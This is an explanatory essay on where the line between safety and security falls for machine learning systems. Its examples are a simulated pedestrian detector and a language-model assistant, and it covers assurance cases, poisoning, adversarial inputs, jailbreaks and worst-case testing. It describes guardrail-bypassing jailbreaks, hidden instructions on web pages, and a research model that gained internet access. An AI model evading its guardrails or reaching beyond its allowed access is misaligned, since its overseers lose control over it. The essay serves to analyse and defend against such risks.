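# Security versus Safety Assurance for Machine Learning Systems

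## What safety, security and assurance mean for a machine learning system

In machine learning, a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Carmakers use it to detect pedestrians, and companies use it to run assistants that answer questions in plain language. Anyone deciding whether such a system is fit for use can draw on two older engineering disciplines. Safety engineering deals with the harm a system may do to people and their surroundings, while security engineering deals with people who try to make a system misbehave or take something valuable from it. Both disciplines involve assurance, the work of producing justified confidence that a system has a stated property.

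That confidence is harder to come by for machine learning than for most engineering. According to CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, control theory lets engineers build aircraft and cars with a validated and extremely low chance of failure, and nothing comparable yet exists for modern machine learning. (The brief uses the word "assurance" more narrowly, for whether human operators can analyse and understand a system.)

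Two systems will serve as examples. One is a pedestrian detector in a car, a model that examines camera images for people so that the car can brake for them. A real example is SMIRK, a research system that Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built and documented in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). It has run only in a simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. The other is a language-model assistant that a company runs on its own servers and that people use over the internet to ask questions, draft text or delegate small tasks. A detector failure can kill someone within seconds, whereas the assistant's failures usually cause harm indirectly, through what a person or another program does with the output.

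### How a model comes to be, and what an attacker can touch

A trained model is a long list of numbers, its weights, together with the arithmetic that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. A program feeds the model an example, measures how far the output falls from the right answer, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats this over a large collection of examples. For the pedestrian detector each example is an image $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, a box that marks where the person stands. If $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and the loss $L$ measures the error on one example, training looks for the weights that make the average loss as small as possible:

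$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This formula has no terms for brakes or injuries. The model learns whatever regularities in the $n$ examples lower the loss, and its developers then have to find out which regularities it learned.

Developers test a machine learning model on examples that were not used to train it. Borg and colleagues generated their images in a driving simulator and divided them by simulated person. The child, the construction worker and the woman in business clothes appear only in the final verification set, so the detector cannot pass by recognising figures from its training images. In deployment, the camera supplies new images without labels, and the model's output goes straight to other software.

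Developing the assistant is a longer process, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides into six stages. Developers collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. They pre-train a base model on that data, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training they refine the base model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. They then integrate the model with other software, release the result, and keep monitoring and updating it. Integration turns a model into a system. The report gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other components.

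An attacker can find something to touch at every stage. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sort attackers by what they control. Some control training data, labels or source code. Others control the model itself, its inputs, or the outside documents it reads, and some can do no more than send it queries. For the two example systems the possibilities look roughly like this:

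| What an attacker may reach | Stage | Pedestrian detector | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and labels | Training | Street images and the boxes that mark people | Web text, and people's ratings of answers |
| Training code | Training | Outside software libraries in the training program | The same |
| Weights | From training onwards | A file on the car's computer | A file on the company's servers |
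| Inputs | Deployment | The scene in front of the camera | The user's message, and any page or document the assistant reads |
| Outputs | Deployment | The signal that a person is ahead | Text, or a command that another program runs |
| Surrounding software | Integration onwards | Radar processing, input filter, brake control | Chat interface, content filters, connected tools |

The two systems differ most in the top row. The makers of a detector can photograph or simulate every training image themselves, whereas the developers of an assistant gather text from sites that other people own. The list includes outputs partly because some attacks alter nothing and require only sending questions and reading the answers.

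### Accidents and hazards, attackers and vulnerabilities

Safety engineers reason backwards from harm. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) defines an accident as an undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss, such as death, injury or property damage. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to an accident if the conditions around it are bad enough. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards for their detector. It can miss a pedestrian, or it can brake for a "ghost", something on the road that is not a person. An attentive driver can still brake for a pedestrian the detector missed, so the team rated that hazard as highly controllable, though very severe. The team rated the controllability of ghost braking as very low because a driver can do nothing about sudden emergency braking.

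The wording of these definitions matters when a system has attackers. The US military standard MIL-STD-882E, quoted in *System Safety* from the systems engineering guide SEBoK, defines a hazard in terms of an "unplanned event". A crash that an attacker planned fits this definition only if "unplanned" means unplanned by the operator. Thomas's phrase, "undesired or unplanned", covers such a crash without that interpretation.

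A fault is a defect that can set off a failure. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* describes a chain in which some circumstance activates a fault, the fault produces an error inside the system, and the error spreads until the system fails to do its job. Suppose a car's vision model was trained without any images of a person pushing a bicycle. That gap is a fault, and it may lie dormant for years. When such a person steps into the road, the gap may cause the model to treat the camera frame as empty, which is an error. The error becomes a failure when the car does not brake.

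Security engineers start by asking who might attack a system. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, name three ingredients of a security problem: an asset that has value, an adversary (or attacker) who wants to steal or damage it, and a vulnerability, which is a weakness the adversary can exploit. A threat is the possibility that an attacker will use a vulnerability against an asset. A threat model describes who might attack and what they want, know and can do. For the assistant, it might include a competitor who wants a copy of the model, knows little about its design and can buy an ordinary account.

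The same flaw can be described in both safety and security terms. The missing bicycles are a fault in the detector even if nobody knows about them. They are also a vulnerability, because someone who wants to cause a crash may find out about them.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers traditionally group the damage an attack can do under three properties. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can obtain information. A competitor breaks it by querying the assistant until its answers reveal details of the model's weights or design. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the system or its data, so it does what its owner intends. A printed pattern that makes the detector overlook the person wearing it breaks integrity. Availability means users get timely and reliable service. Vassilev and colleagues describe "energy-latency" attacks on availability,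 in which an attacker sends queries that make a model use far more energy and time than usual, so other users may have to wait.

Security is commonly defined by confidentiality, integrity and availability, and safety engineers already know the last two. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) treats availability and integrity as attributes of any dependable system, and confidentiality as a concern that security adds. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) finds the same division in practice, where safety arguments routinely cover integrity and availability but confidentiality needs to be added. The reason it gives is partly safety itself, since leaked product details can help someone mount an attack later.

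Language models do not quite fit this scheme. For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse as a further category, in which a user gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's outputs. The attacker is often the customer, and the harm may fall on somebody who has never used the product, though misuse could also be classed under integrity because the assistant no longer does what its owner intended.

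Three kinds of attack target the learned model itself, and each can affect both example systems. An adversarial input changes what the trained model receives, such as a pattern that hides a pedestrian from the camera or a web page with concealed instructions for the assistant that reads it. Data poisoning changes the training data, through tampered street images in the detector's collection or text planted on sites from which the assistant's developers gather data. Model theft gives the attacker a copy of the model, either by taking the weights from the car's computer or by training a new model on the assistant's answers to imitate its behaviour.

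### Working definitions of safety and security

A workable definition of safety is freedom from unacceptable harm that the system causes to people or their surroundings. Security is the system's ability to maintain its confidentiality, integrity and availability under deliberate attack. Both definitions are disputed. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, count protection against malicious misuse as part of safety.

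Lin and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a message sent over a noisy line. The receiver wants the message to arrive unchanged, whether the threat is noise or a person tampering with it. The sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the receiver recomputes it and compares the two. This catches accidental corruption, because noise is very unlikely to change the message and the checksum so that they still match. It does not protect against a person who rewrites the message, since that person can compute a new checksum for the new version. To protect against deliberate rewriting, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

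### The assurance case

Engineers use an assurance case to set out their grounds for confidence in a system. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) defines an assurance case as a structured and auditable collection of arguments, with supporting evidence, that a system meets requirements such as safety and security. A safety case is an assurance case whose top claim is about safety. Bloomfield and colleagues trace the basic form to Toulmin, whose account of reasoning has three main parts: a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claim.

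A claim such as "the car is safe" is too broad to test, so engineers break it into smaller ones. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for automated driving, gives an example. The requirement that a car stop at a crossing when somebody is walking across leads to several requirements on the detector, one of which is to locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres. At that level a case can be very short. Here is one in three lines, with the figures that Borg and colleagues report for SMIRK:

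- Claim: in the conditions it was designed for, the detector misses pedestrians within 50 metres in at most 7% of images.
- Argument: the miss rate on images that represent those conditions, and that played no part in training, is a good guide to the miss rate in use.
- Evidence: on 92,592 such images the detector, with its input filter switched on, missed 3.2%.

The evidence is solid within its scope. The 3.2% is a share of all the images, about 6% of which contain no pedestrian; among images that do contain one, the rate is 3.4%, still well under the limit. The filter rejects images that do not resemble the training data. Without it, the detector missed only 0.18%, but it also raised false alarms in 0.21% of images within 80 metres, above the permitted 0.1%. The filter cut that to 0.015%, and the team accepted more missed pedestrians in exchange. A case that quoted 0.18% would describe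 the detector without the filter, which fails the false-alarm requirement.

The argument depends mostly on the middle line. The "conditions it was designed for" are a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. These conditions are part of the detector's operating profile, the range of inputs and conditions it is expected to encounter, and the argument holds only while the car stays within that profile. The images also come from a simulator with eight human figures. Missing a pedestrian in one image does not necessarily cause a collision, and detecting one does not guarantee that the car will stop in time. In 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian on a collision course, SMIRK braked every time but still hit the pedestrian twice.

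The detector's complete safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York that calls for 34 separate documents and data sets, from a description of the operating environment to a log of erroneous behaviour. With these, someone outside the project can check the case. One requirement limits how often the detector may miss a pedestrian in two or more of five consecutive frames. The text of the requirement sets the limit at 1% of sequences, but the results table uses 3%, and the detector with its filter scored 2.3%. An assessor could ask which limit applies and use the test results to judge the answer.

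Borg and colleagues left security out because they followed ISO 21448, then a draft safety standard for road vehicles. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks.

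## Where the line between safety and security is drawn

By leaving out deliberate attacks, ISO 21448 draws the line between safety and security by intention, and many researchers do the same. Others draw it by the direction in which harm travels or by how directly the harm follows, and some engineers argue against having a line at all. The choice affects who has to look for a given failure and what evidence would settle the matter. Seven cases bring out the disagreements:

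- A hacked car. An attacker gets in through the car's wireless connection and disables the brakes, and the car hits someone.
- A biased medical model. Nobody has attacked it, but it misses disease more often in patients from one group.
- A harmless jailbreak. A user words a request so that a chatbot ignores its restrictions and gives bomb-making advice too poor to be of use.
- Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users got it to post abuse, some out of malice and others to see what would happen, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.
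- Stolen weights. Someone has copied a company's model and has not yet done anything with it.
- A research model online. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).
- A vendor's influence. Also in September 2026, a US appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of the AI company Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

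### Accident or attack

Lin and colleagues define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings. They define AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on the system's data, algorithms or operations. By these definitions, the biased medical model is a safety problem and the stolen weights are a security problem. But if an attacker had planted the bias by tampering with the training data, the medical model would be a security problem, even with the same weights and misdiagnoses.

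Under these definitions, the hacked car is a security matter, but it is less clear that it is also a safety matter. Lin and colleagues call such a crash a safety failure, yet their definition of safety covers only unintended harm, and the attacker intended this crash. Their position is consistent only if "unintended" means unintended by the people who built or run the car. The phrase "unplanned event" in the US military's definition of a hazard must be read the same way for the definition to cover this crash.

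Tay is harder to classify because its users had different motives. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) puts it in a grey area between adversarial and non-adversarial use, since casual users sometimes feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement. Two people could have sent Tay the same message, one to embarrass Microsoft and the other as a joke. An engineer who sorted failures by intent would have to file Tay's two replies separately, even though one fix would prevent both.

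Some failures fall outside both definitions. Suppose a user asks an assistant to write a fraudulent email and the assistant, which has no rule against it, complies. This is not a safety failure, because the user intends the harm, and it is not a security failure, because nobody has attacked the assistant's data, algorithms or operations. Lin and colleagues list deliberate misuse under security elsewhere in their paper, but their formal definition does not cover it. An employee who publishes a model's weights by mistake presents a similar problem, since thieves gain as much as they would from a theft but no attack has taken place. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which Lin and colleagues quote, avoids this problem by defining security as resilience to "technical interference" and counting leaks of source code as interference.

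If no person arranged the research model's internet access, the event was an accident and belongs to safety, unless a model can itself be an adversary. *For Policy's Sake*, a forum post by a lawyer who works in AI governance, shows how easily the two categories are confused. It defines AI security as protection against malicious human actors, then gives the example of stopping autonomous agents from copying themselves, which need not involve a malicious human.

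### The direction of harm

Bloomfield and colleagues (2013) define safety as protecting the environment from the system and security as protecting the system from the environment, regardless of motive. Qi and colleagues use nearly the same division for AI, as does *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a paper for the security company Trail of Bits.

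In the hacked car example, the attack goes into the car and the harm comes out of it. Describing this as a security failure followed by a safety failure seems right, since the engineers responsible for the wireless connection and those responsible for the brakes may both have something to fix. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, points out that safety mechanisms such as remote diagnostic ports and emergency maintenance passwords can also give attackers a way in.

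Bloomfield and colleagues split the claim that a system is safe and secure into security-only issues, safety-only issues, and issues that concern both. The stolen weights are a security-only issue until somebody uses them, the biased model is a safety-only issue, and the hacked car concerns both.

The word "environment" can cover too much, however. Bloomfield and colleagues' definition does not require an attacker, so a flood that ruins a data centre would count as a security failure. Qi and colleagues limit the threat to "malicious external actors", which excludes the flood but also excludes a malicious employee who copies the weights, whom Lin and colleagues count as an adversary. Khlaaf's phrase, "often-adversarial environmental agents or conditions", would include the flood again.

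The criterion also depends on where the system ends, and people can disagree about that. If the system is only OpenAI's research model, the model reaching the internet is a safety problem, because it could harm things outside the system. If the system is the company's whole research network, the model is one component interfering with the rest, and the harm so far has stayed inside. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also depends on where the system ends. The Pentagon regards Anthropic as an outsider with access to a military system. Anthropic could reply that the people who maintain a model are part of the system that keeps it working properly.

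### Whether harmless jailbreaks matter

The direction criterion is relevant to a dispute about jailbreaks. Qi and colleagues report that critics of jailbreak research often cite the example of a chatbot explaining how to build a bomb. These critics argue that the chatbot's answers are inappropriate but naive and impractical, so the jailbreak creates no real safety hazard.

Qi and colleagues reply that this objection judges a security failure by a safety standard. A guardrail is the training and filters a company uses to make a model refuse certain requests, and its integrity is a property of the system. An attacker who gets past the guardrail has compromised that integrity, regardless of how useful the model's answer is. Security researchers routinely study protections separately from what they protect. Qi and colleagues expect this practice to prove useful as models improve, because developers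 will then need guardrails that work.

So the two sides agree that a weak model's answers can do little harm. They disagree about whether we can learn much about stronger models by defeating its guardrail. Qi and colleagues are probably right that we can, provided that developers keep using similar guardrails. The capabilities behind those guardrails have also grown. In a February 2025 letter to a parliamentary committee chair, Peter Kyle, then the UK's Technology Secretary, said that AI capabilities relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months, and gave this as a reason to study the risks (Kyle, 2025).

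The critics are still right that a jailbreak refutes the claim that the guardrail holds against determined users, but not the claim that the model's answers could not help anyone build a weapon. For a weak model, the second claim may be the one a safety case needs. Whether users had to jailbreak the model could also affect who is liable. Qi and colleagues suggest, with caveats, that a US company that released a model with no guardrails could be liable for the resulting harm. If users first had to defeat well-built guardrails, a court might find that the users, not the company, caused the harm.

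### Direct harm, or help for someone else

*On the Meaning of Safety and Security* (Burns, McDermid and Dobson, 1992) distinguishes safety from security by how a failure leads to harm. A system is safety-critical if its failure could harm us immediately and directly, and security-critical if its failure could enable other people to harm us or make it easier for them. The failure need not be deliberate, so a faulty lock that springs open by itself counts as a security failure. Later writers sometimes treat the distinction as one of intent instead. Karanikas (2018), for example, describes Burns and colleagues as classifying events by whether the consequences were intentional.

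Stolen weights fit this distinction well, because they have injured nobody but increase what the thief can do. An employee publishing weights by mistake falls into the same category as theft, because the result is the same. A harmless jailbreak is barely a failure of any kind, since it does no direct harm and gives a would-be bomber almost no help. Anyone who draws the line here will tend to side with the critics of jailbreak research.

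Whether the hacked car is safety-critical or security-critical depends on the component. The brakes are safety-critical because their failure injures people directly, and the wireless unit is security-critical because its failure lets an attacker tamper with the brakes. This distinction helps engineers assign requirements to components, but the car as a whole falls into both categories.

The medical model shows the weakness of the criterion. If a doctor reads the model's output and decides not to treat a patient, the harm is not immediate, and the model has not helped anyone harm the patient the way a broken lock helps a burglar. Many of an assistant's errors have this form because its output usually takes effect through the decisions of a well-meaning person, which makes the criterion harder to apply to assistants than it was to machinery.

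### Two distinctions at once

In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) tried to show how the competing meanings of safety and security differ, without choosing among them. They reviewed existing definitions and found two underlying distinctions, system versus environment and malicious versus accidental, which give the framework its name. They then used these distinctions to classify the definitions used in power grids, nuclear generation and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps.

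In its usual sense, safety concerns accidental harm that the system does to its environment, and security concerns malicious harm that comes from the environment to the system. Two other combinations have no settled name. One is malicious harm that passes out through the system, as when the hacked car hits a pedestrian. The other is accidental harm to the system from outside, such as the flooded data centre. Applied to the seven cases, the criteria give these results:

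| Case | By intent | By direction | By causal route | By both SEMA distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked car | Security | Security, then safety | Safety for the brakes, security for the wireless unit | Malicious, inwards and then outwards |
| Biased medical model | Safety | Safety | Unclear if a doctor acts on the output | Accidental, outwards: safety |
| Harmless jailbreak | Security | Security | Hardly a failure | Inwards, but deliberate rather than malicious |
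| Tay | Depends on each user | Both | Safety, if abusive posts harm readers directly | Mixed motives, both directions |
| Stolen weights | Security | Security | Security | Malicious, inwards: security |
| Research model online | Safety, unless a model can be an adversary | Depends on the system's boundary | Unclear without any harm | Motive and boundary both unclear |
| Vendor's influence | Neither, without an attack | Security, if the vendor is outside | Security, from the Pentagon's side | Inwards, with malice only a possibility |

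The stolen weights are the only case with the same answer in every column. The SEMA column is the most informative, but it often gives a description when a manager might want one word. The terms "malicious" and "accidental" also leave out people who act deliberately but mean no harm, including Tay's curious users and anyone who jailbreaks a chatbot to test it.

A simple contrast between system and environment tends to hide malice that comes from inside the system. Karanikas gives the locked cockpit door as an example of a conflict between safety and security. Such a door keeps hijackers out, but in 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock out the captain before crashing the aircraft and killing everyone on board. Companies that train autonomous models now have to consider a similar danger from inside, which does not depend on the model being malicious.

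Defining safety by the harm and security by the attack, and allowing an event to count as both, removes much of the difficulty. The hacked car is then a safety problem because a pedestrian was injured and a security problem because someone broke into the system. Tay's abusive posts may count as harm regardless of what its users wanted. The research model's internet access is a potential source of harm, and the developer can also include the model as an adversary in its threat model without first deciding whether the model has intentions.

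### The argument that intent should not matter

The systems engineers William Young and Nancy Leveson argue that safety and security engineers are both trying to prevent losses, and that a loss is the same whether or not somebody intended it. An explosion at a chemical plant, for example, kills the same people whether it was an accident or sabotage. They say engineers should therefore start from the losses, work out which states of the system could lead to them, and design the system so that it cannot enter those states through accident or attack.

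The Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, shows why this view is attractive. The centrifuges had to stay below a maximum speed. A control system with an incorrect speed reading might accelerate them when they were already at the limit, whether the error came from a broken sensor or from an attacker supplying false data. A mechanical limiter prevents excess speed in both cases, and its designer does not need to know which one will occur.

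The argument applies to the pedestrian detector up to a point. Glare can hide a person from the camera, and so can a pattern an attacker prints on clothing. A separate radar that can trigger the brakes on its own would help in both cases, though less if the attacker can fool the radar too. Safety engineers can often justify treating two hardware faults as independent, but an attacker can make two components fail together.

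International electrotechnical standards define risk as a combination of probability and severity, and engineers use this definition to decide whether a risk is small enough. *The Notion of Security Risk*, a chapter that discusses a draft cybersecurity guide for standards writers, objects that the definition does not suit security because probability is the wrong notion there. Engineers can estimate the chance that a sensor breaks in a given year from a stock of similar sensors, but the chance that somebody exploits a known weakness depends on who finds it and what they want.

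This objection is weak against the centrifuge example, because a mechanical limiter does not rely on an estimate of how often the controller will fail. It is much stronger against the detector, because SMIRK's developers could measure how often it missed pedestrians but could not rule out such misses. Young and Leveson's argument therefore works best where a design makes a dangerous state impossible. Machine learning components can seldom guarantee this, though the ordinary hardware and software around them sometimes can.

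Zhao objects more generally that closely connected things can still need different names. Doctors distinguish causes, symptoms and treatments, although they deal with all three in every patient. Likewise, a safety assessor looks for evidence such as failure rates and coverage of hazards, while a security assessor looks for coverage of threats and evidence that known attack paths are closed. Young and Leveson could accept this, because they claim that the analysis should begin from one list of losses, which still allows different evidence at later stages. Their list can also be broad, since they let the system's stakeholders decide what counts as a loss. It would include stolen weights if the owner or the public regarded the theft as a loss.

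### Alignment, and "AI safety" as an umbrella

AI adds a third term, alignment, which means that a system's goals and behaviour match what people want or value. Khlaaf argues that the field has confused alignment with safety. In systems engineering, a statement of what stakeholders want from a system is a requirement. Safety is separate, because a system can do exactly what its stakeholders wanted and still hurt somebody. For example, a model might shorten a hospital's waiting lists, as the hospital asked, but harm patients whose illnesses take longer to diagnose. Khlaaf thinks that companies that equate safety with meeting their own intentions can avoid the harder work of looking for hazards.

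Alignment researchers could object that they mean something broader, since "human values" normally include not harming patients. Khlaaf answers that even an intention to avoid harm does not remove the need for a risk assessment, because a complex system can meet a well-meant specification and still fail in ways that nobody explored. This shows that alignment is insufficient for safety, which most alignment researchers could accept. It does not establish Khlaaf's further claim that alignment is no part of safety.

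Companies use the terms differently. In its AI risk framework, the network equipment maker Cisco (2025) describes safety as keeping a system's behaviour aligned with human values and ethics, the equation that Khlaaf rejects. It describes security as protection against unauthorised use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity, and also includes accountability. OpenAI's August 2026 statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, names monitoring, alignment and security as separate standards that must stay ahead of the risks from more capable models. A research model that gains internet access may require all three.

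Many people use "AI safety" for the whole field. Lin and colleagues trace this to early debates about hypothetical machines far more capable than people, where protecting humanity mattered more than the source of the danger. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper, took a narrower view, concentrating on accidents in machine learning and treating security as a neighbouring field. Researchers later included security problems in AI safety, and Qi and colleagues also found writers from the security community who treat AI safety as part of AI security.

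Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend a broad use of the term, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They argue that many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but in practice reserve the term for catastrophes caused by future systems, or treat the field as a branch of safety engineering. In their view, these narrower uses make work on bias, misinformation and privacy look marginal for no good reason. They argue that a broad definition would let funders and governments compare efforts to reduce harm on their merits.

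That is a reasonable way to define a research field, and it would cover most work on the seven cases. But it sorts projects by purpose, which gives an odd result for the stolen weights. The same protection counts as AI safety if a team installs it to stop criminals from using the model, but not if the team wants to keep a trade secret. The distinction doesn't help an assessor decide whether the protection works.

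### What public bodies mean by the words

Formal standards focus less on attackers than the academic debate might suggest. Zhao reports two definitions, neither of which mentions intent: ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and ISO/IEC 27000 defines information security as the preservation of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

US agencies usually distinguish safety from security. Qi and colleagues note that the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology lists them as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. The framework advises AI developers to learn about safety from fields such as transport and healthcare, while a different framework covers cybersecurity. The National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning-enabled systems excluded research on securing such systems against adversaries. DARPA, the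 Pentagon's research agency, funded work on defences against deception in a separate programme.

Nuclear treaties also separate safety, which concerns accidents, from security, which concerns malicious acts. The distinction does not translate easily. Chinese commonly uses *anquan* for both concepts, and Russian uses *bezopasnost*. Menon and Vidalis note that the Dutch pair *veiligheid* and *beveiliging* is unclear too. Zhao proposes that Chinese engineers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao*, a word associated with guarding and protection, for security.

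The UK government founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. According to The Independent, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, gave it a remit that ran from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. On 14 February 2025 Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would gain a team on criminal misuse and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

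How much changed is debatable. In the same press release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that technology experts were unconvinced and worried that the government was turning from safety towards national security. Both accounts can be true if the institute's scientists had done little work on bias anyway. The announcement still gave the public less to expect of the institute than Sunak's description had. Ten days later, Kyle wrote that other government programmes would deal with bias, and that the risks to consider included those from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

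The UK institute's new name uses "security" in a different sense from Bloomfield and colleagues. By their definition, using a model to design a weapon is a safety problem, because the harm goes from the system to the world. The name makes more sense under Burns, McDermid and Dobson's definition, in which a security failure helps other people to do harm, though risks from the models themselves fit that definition poorly. In *AI Security*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) separates the meanings more simply, dividing the subject into security of AI, security with AI and security from AI. Theft of model weights is a problem of security of AI, and most of the UK institute's announced priorities concern security from AI.

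The biased medical model is a safety problem whether the line is drawn by intent or by direction, yet when the government renamed the institute, it singled out this kind of problem as no longer the institute's concern. Official usage has not settled since. The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, without using the word "safety" or "security". In June 2026 it published a joint statement by the UK and Germany on "advanced AI safety and security", and its news page records a partnership with Australia's AI Safety Institute, which has kept the older name.

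The Anthropic ruling also raises the question of whose security is at stake. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. Anthropic's conditions would have limited harm to other people, so they are safety measures by the direction criterion. For the Pentagon, a supplier with influence over a model is a risk to availability and integrity, because it could make the model unavailable or change its behaviour during an operation. A vendor that can alter a model after delivery can use that access to repair a dangerous fault, but also to interfere with the customer's work.

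The judges split two to one. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

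## Why evidence of safety is not evidence of security

Wherever an engineer draws the line between safety and security, somebody has to decide what evidence would justify confidence in either. Most of the numerical evidence for safety comes from tests on ordinary inputs. SMIRK's miss rate of 3.4% on images that contain a pedestrian is one example, and a count of how often an assistant gives dangerous medical advice in a sample of everyday conversations would be another. Such a figure can be accurate and still be a poor guide to what happens when somebody attacks the system. The argument goes like this, with "loss" standing for any numerical measure of how badly the system does on an input:

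1. A statistical safety test estimates the average loss over the operating profile.
2. An attacker chooses the input, instead of waiting for the operating profile to supply it.
3. The average loss can be very low even though the loss on some inputs is very high.
4. Therefore a low average puts no limit on the loss an attacker can cause.

Engineers design safety tests to average over the conditions of actual use. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), a report for the European Space Agency, defines statistical testing as testing with randomly generated cases that have the same probabilities as in actual use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to machine learning. It measures reliability as the probability that a classifier gets an input wrong when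 the input is drawn at random from the operating profile, which is the distribution of inputs expected in use.

An attacker changes the probability of failure. As Qi and colleagues put it, an accident might trigger a failure once in a million times, while an attacker who controls the trigger can cause it every time. Suppose a system fails on one ordinary input in a million, and attackers later send one input in a thousand and always succeed. The overall failure rate rises to about one in a thousand, a thousand times the tested rate. Nobody could have predicted this from the test results, because the test included no attackers.

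The argument does not apply if attackers cannot influence a system's inputs, or if the system has so few possible inputs that engineers can check them all. Neither exception helps much with the two example systems. Anyone can step in front of a car or type a message to an assistant, and there are too many possible inputs to check. Even for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the number of possibilities has about 7,400 digits.

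### Average loss and worst-case loss

Let $\ell_\theta(x)$ be the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on input $x$, let $P$ be the operating profile, and let $A$ be the set of inputs that the threat model allows an attacker to supply. A safety engineer who wants few accidents tries to minimise the expected loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[\ell_\theta(x)\big]$$

A security engineer tries to minimise the largest loss an attacker can cause:

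$$\min_\theta \; \max_{a\in A} \; \ell_\theta(a)$$

Ordinary training pursues the first objective, using a collection of examples in place of $P$. Qi and colleagues point out that companies use the same method to train assistants to refuse harmful requests. The companies gather a large set of such requests and adjust the weights until the assistant seldom complies with them. This lowers the average over that set, but a user looking for a jailbreak tries wordings that the set does not contain.

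*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) combines the two objectives. For each ordinary image $x$ with label $y$, the training program looks for the alteration $\delta$ that does the most damage, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the average of these worst losses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

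This method, known as adversarial training, requires someone to specify the set $S$ of alterations. If $S$ contains only changes too faint for people to notice, success in training is no evidence that the model can withstand a bright sticker.

The choice of set also affects whether evidence of security can count towards safety. The average loss over a set can't exceed the largest loss, so a proven limit on the largest loss would limit accidents too if the set covered the whole operating profile, but it usually covers far less. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested an adversarially trained model that resisted small alterations better than an ordinary model. But under the most severe contrast distortion, the adversarially trained model classified only 55.3% of images correctly, against 85.7% for the ordinary one.

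Dong and colleagues prefer probabilistic measures to worst-case ones. They argue that every application has some acceptable level of risk, so a worst-case guarantee is unnecessary, and that one is rarely achievable for real models. This is persuasive for accidents, but the probability of failure depends on the distribution of inputs, which an attacker can replace. If developers can't obtain a worst-case guarantee either, they lack evidence of security, even if the model performs well on average.

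### What 10,000 tests without a failure establish

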